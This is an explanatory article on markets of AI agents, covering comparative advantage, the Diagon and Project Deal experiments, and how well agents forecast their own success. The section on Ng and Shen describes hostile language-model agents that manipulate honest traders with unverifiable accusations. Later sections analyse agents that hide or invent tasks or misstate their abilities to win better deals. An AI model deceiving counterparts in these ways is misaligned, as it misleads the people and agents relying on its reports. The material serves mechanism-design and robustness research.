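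### Do the agents need to choose their bids?

Gemp and colleagues object that the agents in Economy of Minds "are not economic actors", because they don't adjust their behaviour to earn more. This description is fair, since an agent cannot choose to lower its bid or refuse to take part. Once training ends, payments stop and bids stay fixed, so the auction becomes a permanent order of priority among the agents that wake up. An agent also bids the same amount for a task it does very well as for one it can barely do, if both meet its wake-up condition.

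The objection matters less if one owner runs all the agents and wants a good division of labour. Bankruptcy can then replace careful bidding, and agents that don't choose their bids cannot manipulate them. Gemp and colleagues also restrict choice by requiring agents to bid their honest estimates under the second-price and credit-conserving rules. Only their first-price agents learn to shade their bids.

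The objection is much more serious when agents have separate owners. Bankruptcy removes agents that pay too much, but an agent that pays too little for its inputs gets richer. In Economy of Minds, an agent with no competitors when it first wakes up starts with a bid just above zero, so the agent before it earns almost nothing until a newcomer offers more. An independent owner could respond by raising its agent's bid just enough to win, then lowering it again once the newcomer had gone bankrupt.

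## Do agents specialise and gain from trade without being told to?

In Economy of Minds, agents became specialists because the system deleted the unprofitable ones and made altered copies of the rich ones. Nobody can do that to agents with separate owners, but each may still earn more by specialising in some kinds of work and trading for the rest, even if it is worse than its partner at everything.

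Suppose agent A can do 6 code fixes or 6 summaries in an hour, while agent B can do 1 fix or 3 summaries. Each has 10 hours, and their owners want both kinds of work.

| | Fixes | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents split their time equally | 30 + 5 = 35 | 30 + 15 = 45 |
| B only summarises, and A spends 6 hours on fixes | 36 + 0 = 36 | 24 + 30 = 54 |

A is faster at both tasks, but it gives up a whole fix for every summary it writes, while B gives up only a third of one. B therefore has a *comparative advantage* in summaries, meaning that it gives up less of the other work to produce them, and A has a comparative advantage in fixes. For the same reason, the law firm's agent in the first section worked on the sales figures, although it was the best translator.

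The agents don't need a controller to find these roles. If the price of a fix is 2 summaries, A gives up 1 summary to do a fix and sells it for 2. B can buy a fix for 2 summaries instead of giving up 3 to do one itself. If B buys 5 fixes, it ends up with 5 fixes and 20 summaries, compared with 5 and 15 working alone. A ends up with 31 fixes and 34 summaries, compared with 30 of each. Both gain at any price between 1 and 3 summaries, and the price determines how they share the gain.

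This treats each task as separate. If a task comes between two steps that A is already doing, handing it to B and taking it back may cost more than B saves. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) contains a related proof that, however large a person's advantage over AI at one step, the costs of the neighbouring steps can make it cheapest to leave that step to AI.

### When an owner can copy the stronger agent

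B is useful only because A runs out of time. But A's owner may be able to start a second copy of A. If that copy works for 10 hours in B's place, the two copies can produce 36 fixes and 84 summaries, 30 more summaries than A and B produced together.

Copies still use scarce resources, which Gurney (2026), in *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, lists as compute, time, access and the checking of results. Suppose A's compute costs $6 an hour, and A can write in half an hour the 3 summaries that B writes in an hour. An hour of B's work is then worth at most $3. B is worth running if its own compute costs $1 an hour but not if it costs $4, whatever its comparative advantage.

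People don't run on the same chips as AI. Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a blog post by an economist, argues that comparative advantage could keep people in well-paid work if some limit, such as a shortage of compute, applied to AI but not to them. Two programs that need the same chips face the same limit, so they have to be compared by how much each produces per unit of compute. A small model can come out ahead because it needs so much less compute.

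*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which AI can do any job if it has enough compute, and compute keeps growing. If an essential kind of work were left to people alone, its supply would stay fixed while everything else expanded, so AI ends up doing part or all of every kind of work that growth depends on. People can still work, but they earn at most the value of the compute needed to replace them, and their share of total income approaches zero.

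The same logic applies to A and B. Many competing copies of A would undercut each other until a fix traded for 1 summary, which is all they give up to make one. B would then keep the whole gain from each trade, because an hour of summarising would get it 3 fixes instead of the 1 it could make itself. But B's trades would be a tiny part of the market.

Who profits from a copy of an agent depends on the market's rules. In a simulation by Gurney, 16 route-planning agents and 16 exact copies shared four computing slots. The copies kept their pay when they counted as independent suppliers, but the original owners received it when the copies counted as extra capacity that those owners licensed out. The work was identical in both cases.

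Even without copying, an agent that can do many jobs at once may crowd out the others. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2025) simulated a job market with 100 agents that acted at random. The more jobs an agent could take at once, the more work went to those with the best reputations, and with only one type of job, a single agent could dominate the market. More job types left room for specialists. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (all agents have the same) to 1 (one agent has everything), fell from 0.70 with one job type to 0.24 with 64. Since the agents acted at random, their specialisation came from the market's rules, which kept a separate reputation for each type of job.

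### Specialising without a reason

The theory of comparative advantage assumes that both sides know how to trade. *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Johanson, Hughes and colleagues, 2022), a DeepMind study from before the current generation of agents, tested whether programs could learn this through trial and reward alone. In a simulated world called Fruit Market, programs with different tastes and abilities learned to produce fruit, barter it and eat what they liked. Prices came to reflect how plentiful each fruit was nearby, and some agents became merchants, buying fruit where it was cheap and carrying it to where it was expensive. But changes to the rewards, the ways of making an offer or the design of the agents could prevent trade from developing.

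Language models are trained on text that covers trade, and they adopt roles easily. In *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (2026), agents settled into a stable division of labour without central coordination. A measure of how firmly they kept to it reached 0.985 when their skills were complementary and 0.972 when their skills were identical. Agents with identical skills have no comparative advantage, so comparative advantage can't explain their roles.

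Roles can even slow agents down. Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability*, studied pairs of agents in a cooking game. Each pair could either divide up the steps of a recipe or cook separate soups side by side. To predict which is better, they estimated how much faster the work would go if a second agent did the whole job in parallel:

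speed-up = 1 / (f₁/s₁ + f₂/s₂ + …)

Here f is the share of time that a step takes, and s is how much a second agent speeds up that step. If half the time goes on steps that both agents can do at once (s = 2) and half on a step that needs the only pot (s = 1), the speed-up is 1/(0.25 + 0.5), or about 1.33. When the speed-up is close to 2, the agents should work separately, and when it is close to 1, they should specialise. In larger kitchens, however, the agents tended to specialise even where working separately would in theory have been faster. These agents shared one reward, so self-interest wasn't the cause. One therefore can't infer that agents have gained from a division of labour unless one compares what they produce with what they would have produced without it.

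### Diagon

Liu, Shang and Jin (2026), in *When Agent Markets Arrive*, made that comparison in Diagon, a market where language-model agents hire one another. Its 25 agents come from five model families, and every family has one agent for each of five skills: coding, data science, documents and finance, data queries, and web and media. A skill is a package of documentation and helper scripts. The market draws on 234 tasks from three existing tests of AI agents and runs for 24 rounds. Each round works like this:

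1. Every agent receives two tasks and must offer them to the others. It may not do them itself.
2. Agents that want a task send sealed bids, each with a price and a description of how they would do the work.
3. The hiring agent chooses a bid by price, reputation and proposed approach.
4. The winner picks a Claude model and any skill packages it has, and has that model do the work.
5. The hiring agent inspects the result and pays between 50% and 100% of the agreed price. The percentage goes on both agents' records.

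Every six rounds, the market replaces the poorest agent with a new one that has the richest agent's model and skills but no record.

For comparison, Liu and colleagues had the same agents do all their own tasks. They ran each condition ten times. With trade, the surplus (the value of the work delivered minus the cost of computing) was 1.58 times as high per completed task and 1.55 times as high per dollar of computing. The work was also better, and wealth was more evenly spread, with a Gini coefficient of 0.33 instead of 0.42.

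An earlier version of the study, based on three runs, reported that traders became 3.2 times as rich as agents working alone. But according to its formulas, bad work reduced the reward for an agent working alone, while an agent that hired another still collected the full reward. The newer figure takes quality into account in both cases.

Trade was compulsory, so the experiment doesn't show that agents would have chosen it. The gain also depends on each agent having only one skill. The skill packages are files, so an owner could copy all five into one agent with almost no effort. Outside an experiment, skills would stay scarce only if their owners kept them private or if they depended on something harder to copy, such as access to a database.

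#### Roles and partners

No rule set which contracts the agents should seek, but some model families came to win more contracts than they gave out, and others did the reverse. These roles probably reflect how each family bid more than how well it worked, because every agent used the same set of Claude models to carry out its contracts. In the three early runs, DeepSeek's agents typically bid $2.50 for a contract, while Claude's and GPT's bid $4 to $5.

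Agents also formed lasting partnerships. Among pairs of agents that had traded, the share in which each had hired the other was far above the roughly 8% expected by chance. A partner with a known record is valuable in a market where the buyer decides how much to pay after seeing the work.

#### Payment disputes

Hiring agents could recognise excellent work and complete failures, but they were poor judges of anything in between. For work that scored above zero but below half marks, the correlation between quality and payment was only 0.16. Of the work that scored at least half marks, 14% was underpaid, which in the early runs meant the worker received less than 95% of the agreed price.

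Underpaying saves a buyer money immediately, but it goes on a record that later bidders can see. Agents that had paid more generously tended to end up richer (a correlation of 0.44), which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that the market gradually pushes bad payers aside. Differences between the model families could explain part of the correlation. Claude's agents had lower reputations and less wealth in the early runs, but they also used the most expensive model for their decisions, which cost about 13 times as much as the cheapest.

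#### Changing the rules

Telling agents which model family they were dealing with had the largest effect of any change. Agents came to prefer their own family, so trade between families fell sharply, and neither the quality of the work nor the agents' wealth improved. The harm was probably limited because each family had an agent for every skill, so a buyer could still find the right specialist within its own family. If one family were much better at coding and another at finance, the same preference would do more harm.

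Replacing agents six times as fast lowered both quality and wealth. This change gave agents less time to build a record and less reason to protect one, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

Instructions to be honest or collaborative did not reliably reduce payment problems. In the earlier version, "honest" agents had more disputes than agents with adversarial instructions, but each condition was run only once, and the result disappeared with ten runs.

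Finally, an agent spends about the same on reading offers, bidding and judging results whether a contract is large or small. In Diagon, these transaction costs exceeded the gain from handing over a single task, so each contract in the main experiment covered a batch of ten similar units of work.

### A marketplace under attack

In Diagon, buyers who underpaid still had to pay at least 50% of what they owed. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) tested which rules keep trade going in a harsher market, where a partner can take the goods and give nothing back.

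The market has 18 agents, all using DeepSeek-V3, which are told to maximise their own utility and have no obligation to cooperate. There are three goods, and six agents make each one. An agent loses 1 point for every unit it produces. It gains 3 points for every unit it consumes of a good it doesn't make, and nothing from consuming its own. If it makes two units and trades each for a unit of another good, it earns 3 + 3 − 2 = 4 points. If it doesn't trade, it gains nothing and loses a point for each unit it makes. The division of labour is therefore fixed from the start, and the experiment tests whether the agents can trust one another enough to profit from it.

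Agents barter with seven to nine neighbours and can always send messages. When an agent receives an offer, it can accept, refuse, or take the goods without delivering what it owes. Ng and Shen added four hostile agents after round 50, four more after round 100 and eight after round 150. The hostile agents followed a fixed script and cheated on every trade. The table shows how many points the average honest agent earned under each set of rules.

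| Rule added to free communication | Rounds 1–50, no hostile agents | Rounds 151–200, 16 hostile agents | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation: a neutral program carries out the trade | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Rewiring: agents choose their neighbours | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Governance: a regulator warns, fines and suspends | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| No added rule | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts: breaking one costs 6 points | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
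| Reputation: everyone sees a trust score | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Courts: a victim pays 1 point to complain | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Sanctions: pay 1 point to cost another agent 3 | 189 | 160 | 685 |

Trade continued even without an added rule. Honest agents still earned almost 6 points a round at the end, when nearly half the participants were cheats. Every agent could see its own history with each partner and refuse to deal with those that had cheated it. This may also be why a public trust score added nothing.

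Mediation did best because it prevents cheating instead of punishing it afterwards. If both sides hand a trade to the mediator, it delivers both sets of goods. The service is free, takes one action, and leaves an honest agent no worse off. The agents sent 57.8% of their trades through the mediator.

With contracts, agents made only 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 without any added rule. Contracts should have offered similar protection, since the penalty for breaking one was twice the value of a single unit, but agents had to propose, review and sign a contract before anyone delivered. Of 4,817 contracts, the other side rejected 723 and let 725 expire, and agents broke about a fifth of those that came due.

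Ng and Shen attribute the poor result of sanctions to free-riding, since each agent would rather let another pay for the punishment. This explanation is incomplete. If nobody punished anyone, the market with sanctions should have earned about as much as the one without an added rule, but it earned 40% less even before the first hostile agent arrived. Honest agents may have punished one another, or the threat of punishment may have discouraged them from trading.

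Next, Ng and Shen tried to break mediation with hostile language-model agents. The most effective ones cited real trades and then accused a partner of bad intentions, such as saving its best offers for someone else. The victim could confirm the trade but not the accusation. These accusations, together with a flood of bait offers, lowered honest agents' points by 13.3%, to 1,350. In the first 50 rounds after the attackers arrived, honest agents made 28.5% fewer trades with each other than under the scripted attack.

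Each figure comes from a single run, so the exact ranking may not be reliable. Honest agents scored a total of 1,773 against the first version of the language-model attackers, 217 points more than under the scripted attack. Mediation led rewiring by only 204 points. The clumsy attackers may have helped by giving honest agents more partners to trade with, as Ng and Shen suggest, but chance could also produce differences of this size. The wide gap between mediation and sanctions is more likely to appear again in repeated runs.

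This kind of mediator also can only work with goods that it can count and hand over. It would not have settled the disputes in Diagon, where the worker delivered something and the disagreement was about its quality.

### Who gains when one negotiator is stronger

Comparative advantage guarantees that trade can produce a gain, but how the agents split it depends on their bargaining. In the opening example, a price just over 1 summary per fix gives B almost all of the gain, and a price just under 3 gives almost all of it to A. An agent that negotiates better might therefore take most of the gain for its owner.

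Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with real belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to sell and buy. Each person got an agent with a budget of $100, and the agents posted offers, haggled and closed deals for a week without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

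The same market ran three more times for comparison. In two of the four runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person had an equal chance of getting Opus or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, and Opus sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65.

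Better prices for one side don't raise welfare. The extra deals could raise it, but only if they weren't taken from people with weaker agents and the buyers wanted the goods. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. Anthropic also cautions that the price difference may be overstated, since Opus agents may have been better at finding promising deals in the first place.

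An agent's instructions mattered less than its model. Sellers who told their agents to bargain aggressively got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of this came from their higher asking prices. Buyers who gave the same instruction did not pay less.

Simulated bargaining in supply chains supports the same conclusion. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), buyers with the strongest models took 15.9 percentage points more of the surplus than theory predicts, and buyers with mid-range models took 8.1 points more. The weakest models averaged close to the prediction, but their results varied widely. Outcomes also tended towards equal shares. When one side was much more patient than the other, theory predicts it would get close to 90% of the surplus, but patient buyers got about 71% and patient sellers about 60%.

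In Project Deal, the people with weaker agents mostly failed to notice. On a scale where 4 means a fair deal, participants gave an average of 4.05 to deals made by Opus and 4.06 to deals made by Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results of their Opus run and 11 those of their Haiku run, a split that could easily be due to chance. Someone who can't tell that an agent is getting poor prices has no reason to replace it, so competition between providers may do little to close the gap in prices.

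## Do agents know which tasks they can do?

Honest agents can still divide work badly if they misjudge their own ability, as A did with the sales figures. *MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) uses a simple model to show what a buyer gains when agents know their own ability.

Suppose a finished task is worth 10 to the buyer. A cheap agent spends 1 on an attempt and can do 50% of such tasks. An expensive agent spends 3 and can do 80%, and whether one agent can do a task is independent of whether the other can. Before bidding, each agent learns whether it can do the task. The buyer pays only for success, so an agent that can do the task bids its cost and one that can't doesn't bid. The lowest bid wins.

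| Who can do the task | Chance | Winner | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cheap agent, and perhaps the other too | 50% | Cheap agent | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| Only the expensive agent | 40% | Expensive agent | 10 − 3 = 7 |
| Neither | 10% | Nobody | 0 |

Average welfare is 0.5 × 9 + 0.4 × 7 = 7.3. It would be 0.8 × 10 − 3 = 5 if the buyer always used the expensive agent, and 4 if the buyer always used the cheap one. Running both at once succeeds 90% of the time but always costs 4, so welfare is again 5.

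Fradkin and Krishnan don't consider a buyer that tries the cheap agent first and uses the expensive one only if the cheap one fails. That would yield 6.5, so bidding has a much smaller advantage when failures are easy to detect and there is time for a second attempt.

The auction's advantage depends entirely on the agents' knowledge of which tasks they can do. Suppose each agent knows only its average success rate. To break even, the cheap agent must charge 1/0.5 = 2 per success and the expensive one 3/0.8 = 3.75. The cheap agent then wins every time, and welfare is 4, less than if the buyer had skipped the auction and always used the expensive agent. The agents don't have to be certain about each task, but their bids must give the buyer information it doesn't already have.

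### Six models and 93 software tasks

Fradkin and Krishnan tested this assumption on 93 issues from open-source Python projects, each with tests that check the fix. Six models, all since replaced, estimated their chance of solving each issue in one attempt and the number of tokens they would need. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and the model's owner pays for them.

| Model | Average stated chance | Actual pass rate | Tokens used, as a multiple of the forecast |
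|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 31 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 2.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 8.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 11 |

Gemini, Opus and GPT-5.2 solved the same number of issues, but their average predicted chances of success differed by up to 30 percentage points. Only the two Claude models made forecasts that were better than using the model's overall pass rate as the forecast for every task.

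The forecast prompt may have caused part of the error. It gave the models the issue and the test commands, but they solved the issues with a command line, repeated test runs and several rounds of revision. A model that based its forecast on giving a single short answer would have underestimated its chance of success and its token use, as the GPT models did. This can't explain Gemini's overconfidence.

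### From forecasts to bids

Fradkin and Krishnan turned these forecasts into bids by assuming that a model loses $2 whenever it fails. A model that puts its chance of success at p breaks even when it bids

(token cost + 2 × (1 − p)) / p

because its expected payment, p times the bid, then covers its tokens and the expected penalty. In each simulated auction, one model faced a random price limit between $0 and $1. If its bid was below the limit, it won and received the limit as its price. As in a second-price auction, it had no reason to bid anything but its break-even price.

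Ignoring token costs, Gemini would bid about $0.15 at its average stated chance of passing. That is below 85% of the possible limits, and Gemini actually won 84.6% of its auctions. GPT-5.2 would bid $1.16 at its average stated chance, which is more than any limit, so it could win only on tasks where it was unusually confident, and it won 5.4% of its auctions. If both had stated their true pass rate of 80.6%, each would have bid about $0.48 and won about half the time.

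A model with full information would bid only for tasks it could do. GPT-5.2 earned 0.6 cents per task, but would have earned 38.5 cents with full information. Gemini earned 30.3 cents and would have earned 39.1 cents.

Gemini's profit is hard to reconcile with the $2 penalty for failure. It failed 19.4% of the tasks, which should have cost it about 39 cents per auction won. A rough calculation leaves it with about 6 cents per task. It would have kept more if it had mostly lost the auctions for tasks it would have failed, but its forecasts were too poor for that. The reported profits may therefore understate the cost of overconfidence.

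### Why a correct average is not enough

As a remedy, Fradkin and Krishnan showed each model a summary of its record on the other tasks, including its pass rate, its average stated chance of success and how far it had underestimated its token use. Where possible, the summary also included the model's results on other issues from the same project. The average stated chance rose from 72.7% to 80.6%, close to the average pass rate of 79.0%, and a standard measure of calibration error fell from 0.107 to 0.062. But average profit barely changed, from 8.5 to 8.2 cents per task, and the gap to full information only shrank from 24 to 23 cents.

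The summary improved the models' calibration but probably did little for their *discrimination*, the ability to give higher chances to tasks they will complete than to tasks they will fail. The two agents that knew only their average success rates were perfectly calibrated, since one said 50% for every task and completed half of them, and the other said 80% and completed 80%. But their bids were useless for deciding which of them should do a particular task.

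Researchers often measure discrimination by pairing tasks the agent completed with tasks it failed, and counting how often it gave the completed task the higher chance of success. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, show that improving calibration need not improve discrimination. When GPT-5.2-Codex judged finished code changes, its calibration error was 0.42 and its discrimination score was 0.58. A simple rescaling of its stated chances cut the calibration error to 0.01 but left their order unchanged, so the model was no better at telling good changes from bad ones.

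A buyer with good records can do this rescaling itself. *Agora* (2026) describes an auction that corrects the agents' stated confidence before using their bids. The auction matched or beat other ways of routing tasks among the same agents. However, the correction can fail on unfamiliar kinds of task, and the system may then have to fall back on its strongest agent.

Calibration still matters because it determines where an agent draws the line between accepting and refusing work. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models nine coding contracts in a row. Each contract paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, and the model could do about half of them. A model that accepted every contract would break even on average, while one that knew exactly which it could do would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. After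 seeing its early failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut its acceptance rate to about half. Its profit rose, although it got no better at telling which tasks it could do. It could already do this to some extent, but had been too confident to turn down the doubtful ones. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and kept earning about nothing. Both models made reasonable decisions given their stated chances of success, but those estimates were too high.

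### Bidding for real work

Fradkin and Krishnan also had their six models bid for real work on 50 of the issues. Each model named a price and its chance of success, p. The operator paid for the computing and gave each task to the bidder with the highest score:

p × (value of the task − price) − (1 − p) × penalty − expected cost

The winner wrote one code change without being able to run the tests. If it failed, a different model could make a second attempt.

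| How the operator chose the model | Issues solved, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Bids, first run | 29 |
| Bids, second run | 23 |
| Bids from models that had seen their own record | 28 |
| A single controller, GPT-5.2-pro, chose | 27 |
| GPT-5.2 made every attempt | 24 |

The two runs of the same market differed by six issues, and no other difference in the table is larger, so the experiment can't show which method is best. In the second run, Gemini bid confidently and won many tasks over better-suited models, but then did badly at them.

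Tools made a larger difference. GPT-5.2 solved 37 of the same issues when it could run tests and revise its work. Its average forecast of 63% on the full set was therefore too low for an agent with good tools and probably too high for one without them. A useful forecast has to account for the whole agent, including its tools and budget.

With different tools and twice the time limit, GPT-5.2 solved 35 issues, but it used 321 million tokens, compared with 5.8 million for the first run of the market. Fradkin and Krishnan suggest that agents could eventually bid a schedule instead of a single price, giving their chance of success at each level of spending. The buyer could then decide how much a better chance is worth, but agents would also have to make many more forecasts about themselves.

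### Harder tasks and newer models

The models in MarketBench succeeded on most tasks, which limited how overconfident they could be. Kaddour and colleagues used 100 harder software tasks and had a separate copy of each model read the code and forecast the result before any attempt. Gemini 3 Pro's average forecast was a 99% chance of success, but it succeeded 22% of the time. Its preview version had forecast 92.9% in MarketBench, where the tasks were far easier for it, so the model's confidence did not reflect how hard the work was.

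The discrimination scores before the attempt were 0.53 for Gemini, 0.62 for GPT-5.2-Codex and 0.64 for Claude Opus 4.5. The scores were slightly lower after the models saw the finished code, although the differences could be due to chance. In one case, a model estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because it doubted that it could find the exact name of a browser setting. It raised its estimate to 82% after reading a plausible-looking solution, but the solution failed. The three models agreed on whether an attempt would succeed for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right. If all bidders expect to succeed at almost every task, a buyer can't use their bids to find the one that will succeed.

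These three models have also been replaced, but overconfidence persists in current ones. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra engineering tasks with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. The models could test their work on some cases but were scored on hidden ones. Given the task and the log of the run, every model overestimated the score on the hidden cases, by 13 to 40 percentage points and by 21 on average. The models scored 18 points lower on the hidden cases than on the visible ones, so they would have done about as well by predicting the score they could see. The benchmark excluded tasks on which leading models did well, which makes overestimates more likely than in ordinary work.

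Not every recent model overrates itself. In *your agents are not time aware*, a preliminary study of coding agents, GPT-5.6 Sol consistently overestimated how well it had done, while Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated itself, typically by more than 10%. If the two bid against each other based on such estimates, Sol would have an advantage unrelated to skill. But the models in this study and in OWE-Bench made their estimates after doing the work, whereas a bidder must estimate beforehand.

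### Forecasting the cost

An agent must also predict what a task will cost. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that models consistently underestimated the tokens they needed for coding tasks, as the models in MarketBench did. The forecast itself typically cost less than half as much as the task, but for two older Claude models it cost more than twice as much. If six bidders each spent a fifth of a task's cost on a forecast, the forecasts together would cost more than the task.

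Forecasts of time tend to err in the other direction. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked three recent models how long each of 222 tasks would take them, then timed them in separate runs. Depending on the model, 63% to 83% of the forecasts were too high. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 2.6 for Claude Fable 5.1, 2.9 for GPT-6 Astra and 3.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

These errors are easier to correct than a lack of discrimination, because the forecasts rose roughly in proportion to the actual times. Sol's forecasts were about three times too high for short and long tasks alike, so a buyer could divide them by three to remove the bias, though the scatter would remain.

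Agents also misjudge how much budget a task needs once they have started it. In *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), leading models kept spending on tasks they were unlikely to finish instead of warning the user early. More capable models were only slightly better at judging their remaining budget (a correlation of about 0.35), so a buyer can't assume that a strong agent will stop when it is unlikely to finish.

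### What does an agent know that others don't?

Even an accurate forecast adds little to an agent's bid if the buyer could have made the same forecast. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) had six recent models read research papers, propose experiments and forecast the results. Their forecasts beat a simple base rate, but weren't measurably more accurate than those of a fresh copy of the same model that saw only the paper and the plans, not the first copy's reading and reasoning. The forecasts were about experiments rather than the models' own success, but the result suggests that an agent's preparation doesn't necessarily give it private information worth including in a bid.

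Other models' results may predict an agent's weaknesses better than the agent can. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) compared ways for a model that interprets images to decide which kinds of question to hand to another model. Choosing by other models' average accuracy scored 0.84, while choosing by the probability the model gave its own answers scored 0.22 at best. Models tend to do badly on the same tasks, so a shared record of results can reveal a lot about how an agent would do on a task it has never tried. The record is less useful to a buyer choosing between agents, because it reveals less about how each one differs from the rest.

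### Training agents to predict failure

Developers can train an agent's forecasts directly. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, did this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, on simulated household tasks, text games and online shopping. At every step the model stated its chance of eventually succeeding, c. Once the outcome Y was known (1 for success and 0 for failure), training rewarded each statement with

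1 − (c − Y)²

If the true chance of success is 70%, the average reward is highest when the model's estimate is also 70%. In tests on recorded attempts, the discrimination score rose from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85. Part of this gain came from learning that long attempts usually fail, which doesn't help with predictions made before an attempt begins. When the model acted live on the household tasks, discrimination in the first few steps improved by only 0.05 to 0.10, while calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12.

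The trained model could recognise from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. The first ability is more useful for allocation because agents bid before they start. The model learned this ability from hundreds of games whose outcomes a program could check, but an agent bidding for unfamiliar work may have no such record to learn from.

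## What happens when an agent gains by misstating its ability?

An agent that knows exactly what it can do may still misreport its abilities if doing so brings it better work or higher pay. Researchers first studied such lies in a simple setting where agents misreport their tasks rather than their abilities.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996), in *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, its application to task oriented domains*, consider two agents that each start with a list of tasks they could do alone. The agents announce their lists and then redistribute the tasks to save effort, without paying one another. The negotiation rule picks the division that maximises the product of their savings and breaks ties with a coin toss.

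Suppose two delivery agents share a depot, and each has letters for the same two addresses, one 1 km away and the other 2 km away in the opposite direction. Working alone, each agent would travel 2 + 4 = 6 km, including returns to the depot. If they split the addresses, one travels 2 km and the other 4 km. Both would prefer the nearer address, so they toss a coin, and each saves 3 km on average.

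Agent 1 can do better by hiding its letter for the near address. It then seems to need only a 4 km trip, so taking the far address would save it nothing. The only split that seems to benefit both agents sends agent 1 to the near address. It also delivers the hidden letter there, so it now saves 4 km every time.

An agent can also gain by inventing a letter. If agent 1 claims to have a letter for an address 3 km beyond the near one, agent 2 won't accept any split that sends it that far. Agent 1 therefore gets that side of town, delivers to the near address and turns back. Zlotkin and Rosenschein call the invented letter a *phantom* task.

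### A lottery that discourages lying

An agent no longer gains from either lie if a lottery decides which agent does all the work, with the chances set so that both agents expect the same saving. If both agents give honest lists, each has a 50% chance of making the whole 6 km trip, so it still travels 3 km on average.

If agent 1 hides the near letter, its chance of doing everything falls to one third. But when agent 2 does the work, agent 1 must still travel 2 km to deliver the hidden letter, so its average distance is 6/3 + 2 × 2/3, or about 3.3 km. If agent 1 invents the distant letter, its chance of doing everything rises to three quarters, and it travels 4.5 km on average. The other quarter of the time, agent 2 asks for a letter that doesn't exist.

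An agent can avoid being caught in this way with a *decoy*, a false task that it can produce on demand, for instance by quickly writing a letter. Whether decoys pay depends on how the costs of tasks combine:

| Type of cost | Condition | Example | Lies that can pay under the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subadditive | Doing two sets of tasks together never costs more than doing them separately | Delivery rounds | Decoys, and phantoms if there is no penalty |
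| Concave | An extra task never adds more to a large set of tasks than to a smaller set within it | Database queries that share steps | None |
| Modular | The joint cost is the sum of the two costs minus the cost of the shared tasks | Faxes that cost one connection per destination | None |

Each type in the table includes the ones below it. The first example has concave costs because its roads form no loops.

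In a delivery example with a loop, agent 1 needs 6 km for its own letters, agent 2 needs 4 km, and one agent could deliver everything in 7 km. If both are honest, a lottery decides who does all the work, and each saves 1.5 km on average. Agent 1 then adds a decoy letter, which would not lengthen its own round but would lengthen the joint round to 9 km. This slightly lowers agent 1's chance of being chosen to do all the work, and if it is chosen, it can skip the decoy. Its average saving rises to 1.72 km, while agent 2's falls to 0.5 km. Zlotkin and Rosenschein prove that an agent that knows its own tasks take more work than the other's can always construct a decoy that may help it and never hurts it.

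*Lies in Multiagent Subadditive Task Oriented Domains* finds the same pattern with more than two agents. But *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* points out that hiding a task can benefit an agent again when another agent's work can complete that task by accident. For example, an agent that needs a bug fixed could keep quiet about it if another agent is about to rewrite that part of the program.

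The lottery also requires that a single agent has time to do all the tasks and that both agents could do each task at the same cost. If their skills differ, agents can also lie about those skills.

### When the cheapest agent often fails

A second-price auction gives agents a reason to report their costs honestly, but it can choose the wrong agent if some are unreliable. Ramchurn, Mezzetti and colleagues (2014) give an example in *Trust-Based Mechanisms for Robust and Efficient Task Allocation*, where an auction on cost alone picks a data centre that charges £5 and succeeds 10% of the time over one that charges £10 and always succeeds.

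*Mechanism Design with Execution Uncertainty* (Porter, Ronen and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with three agents and a task worth 210 to the buyer. An agent that attempts the task pays its cost even if it fails.

| Agent | Cost of an attempt | Chance of success | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 50% | 105 − 30 = 75 |
| 2 | 100 | 100% | 210 − 100 = 110 |
| 3 | 60 | 90% | 189 − 60 = 129 |

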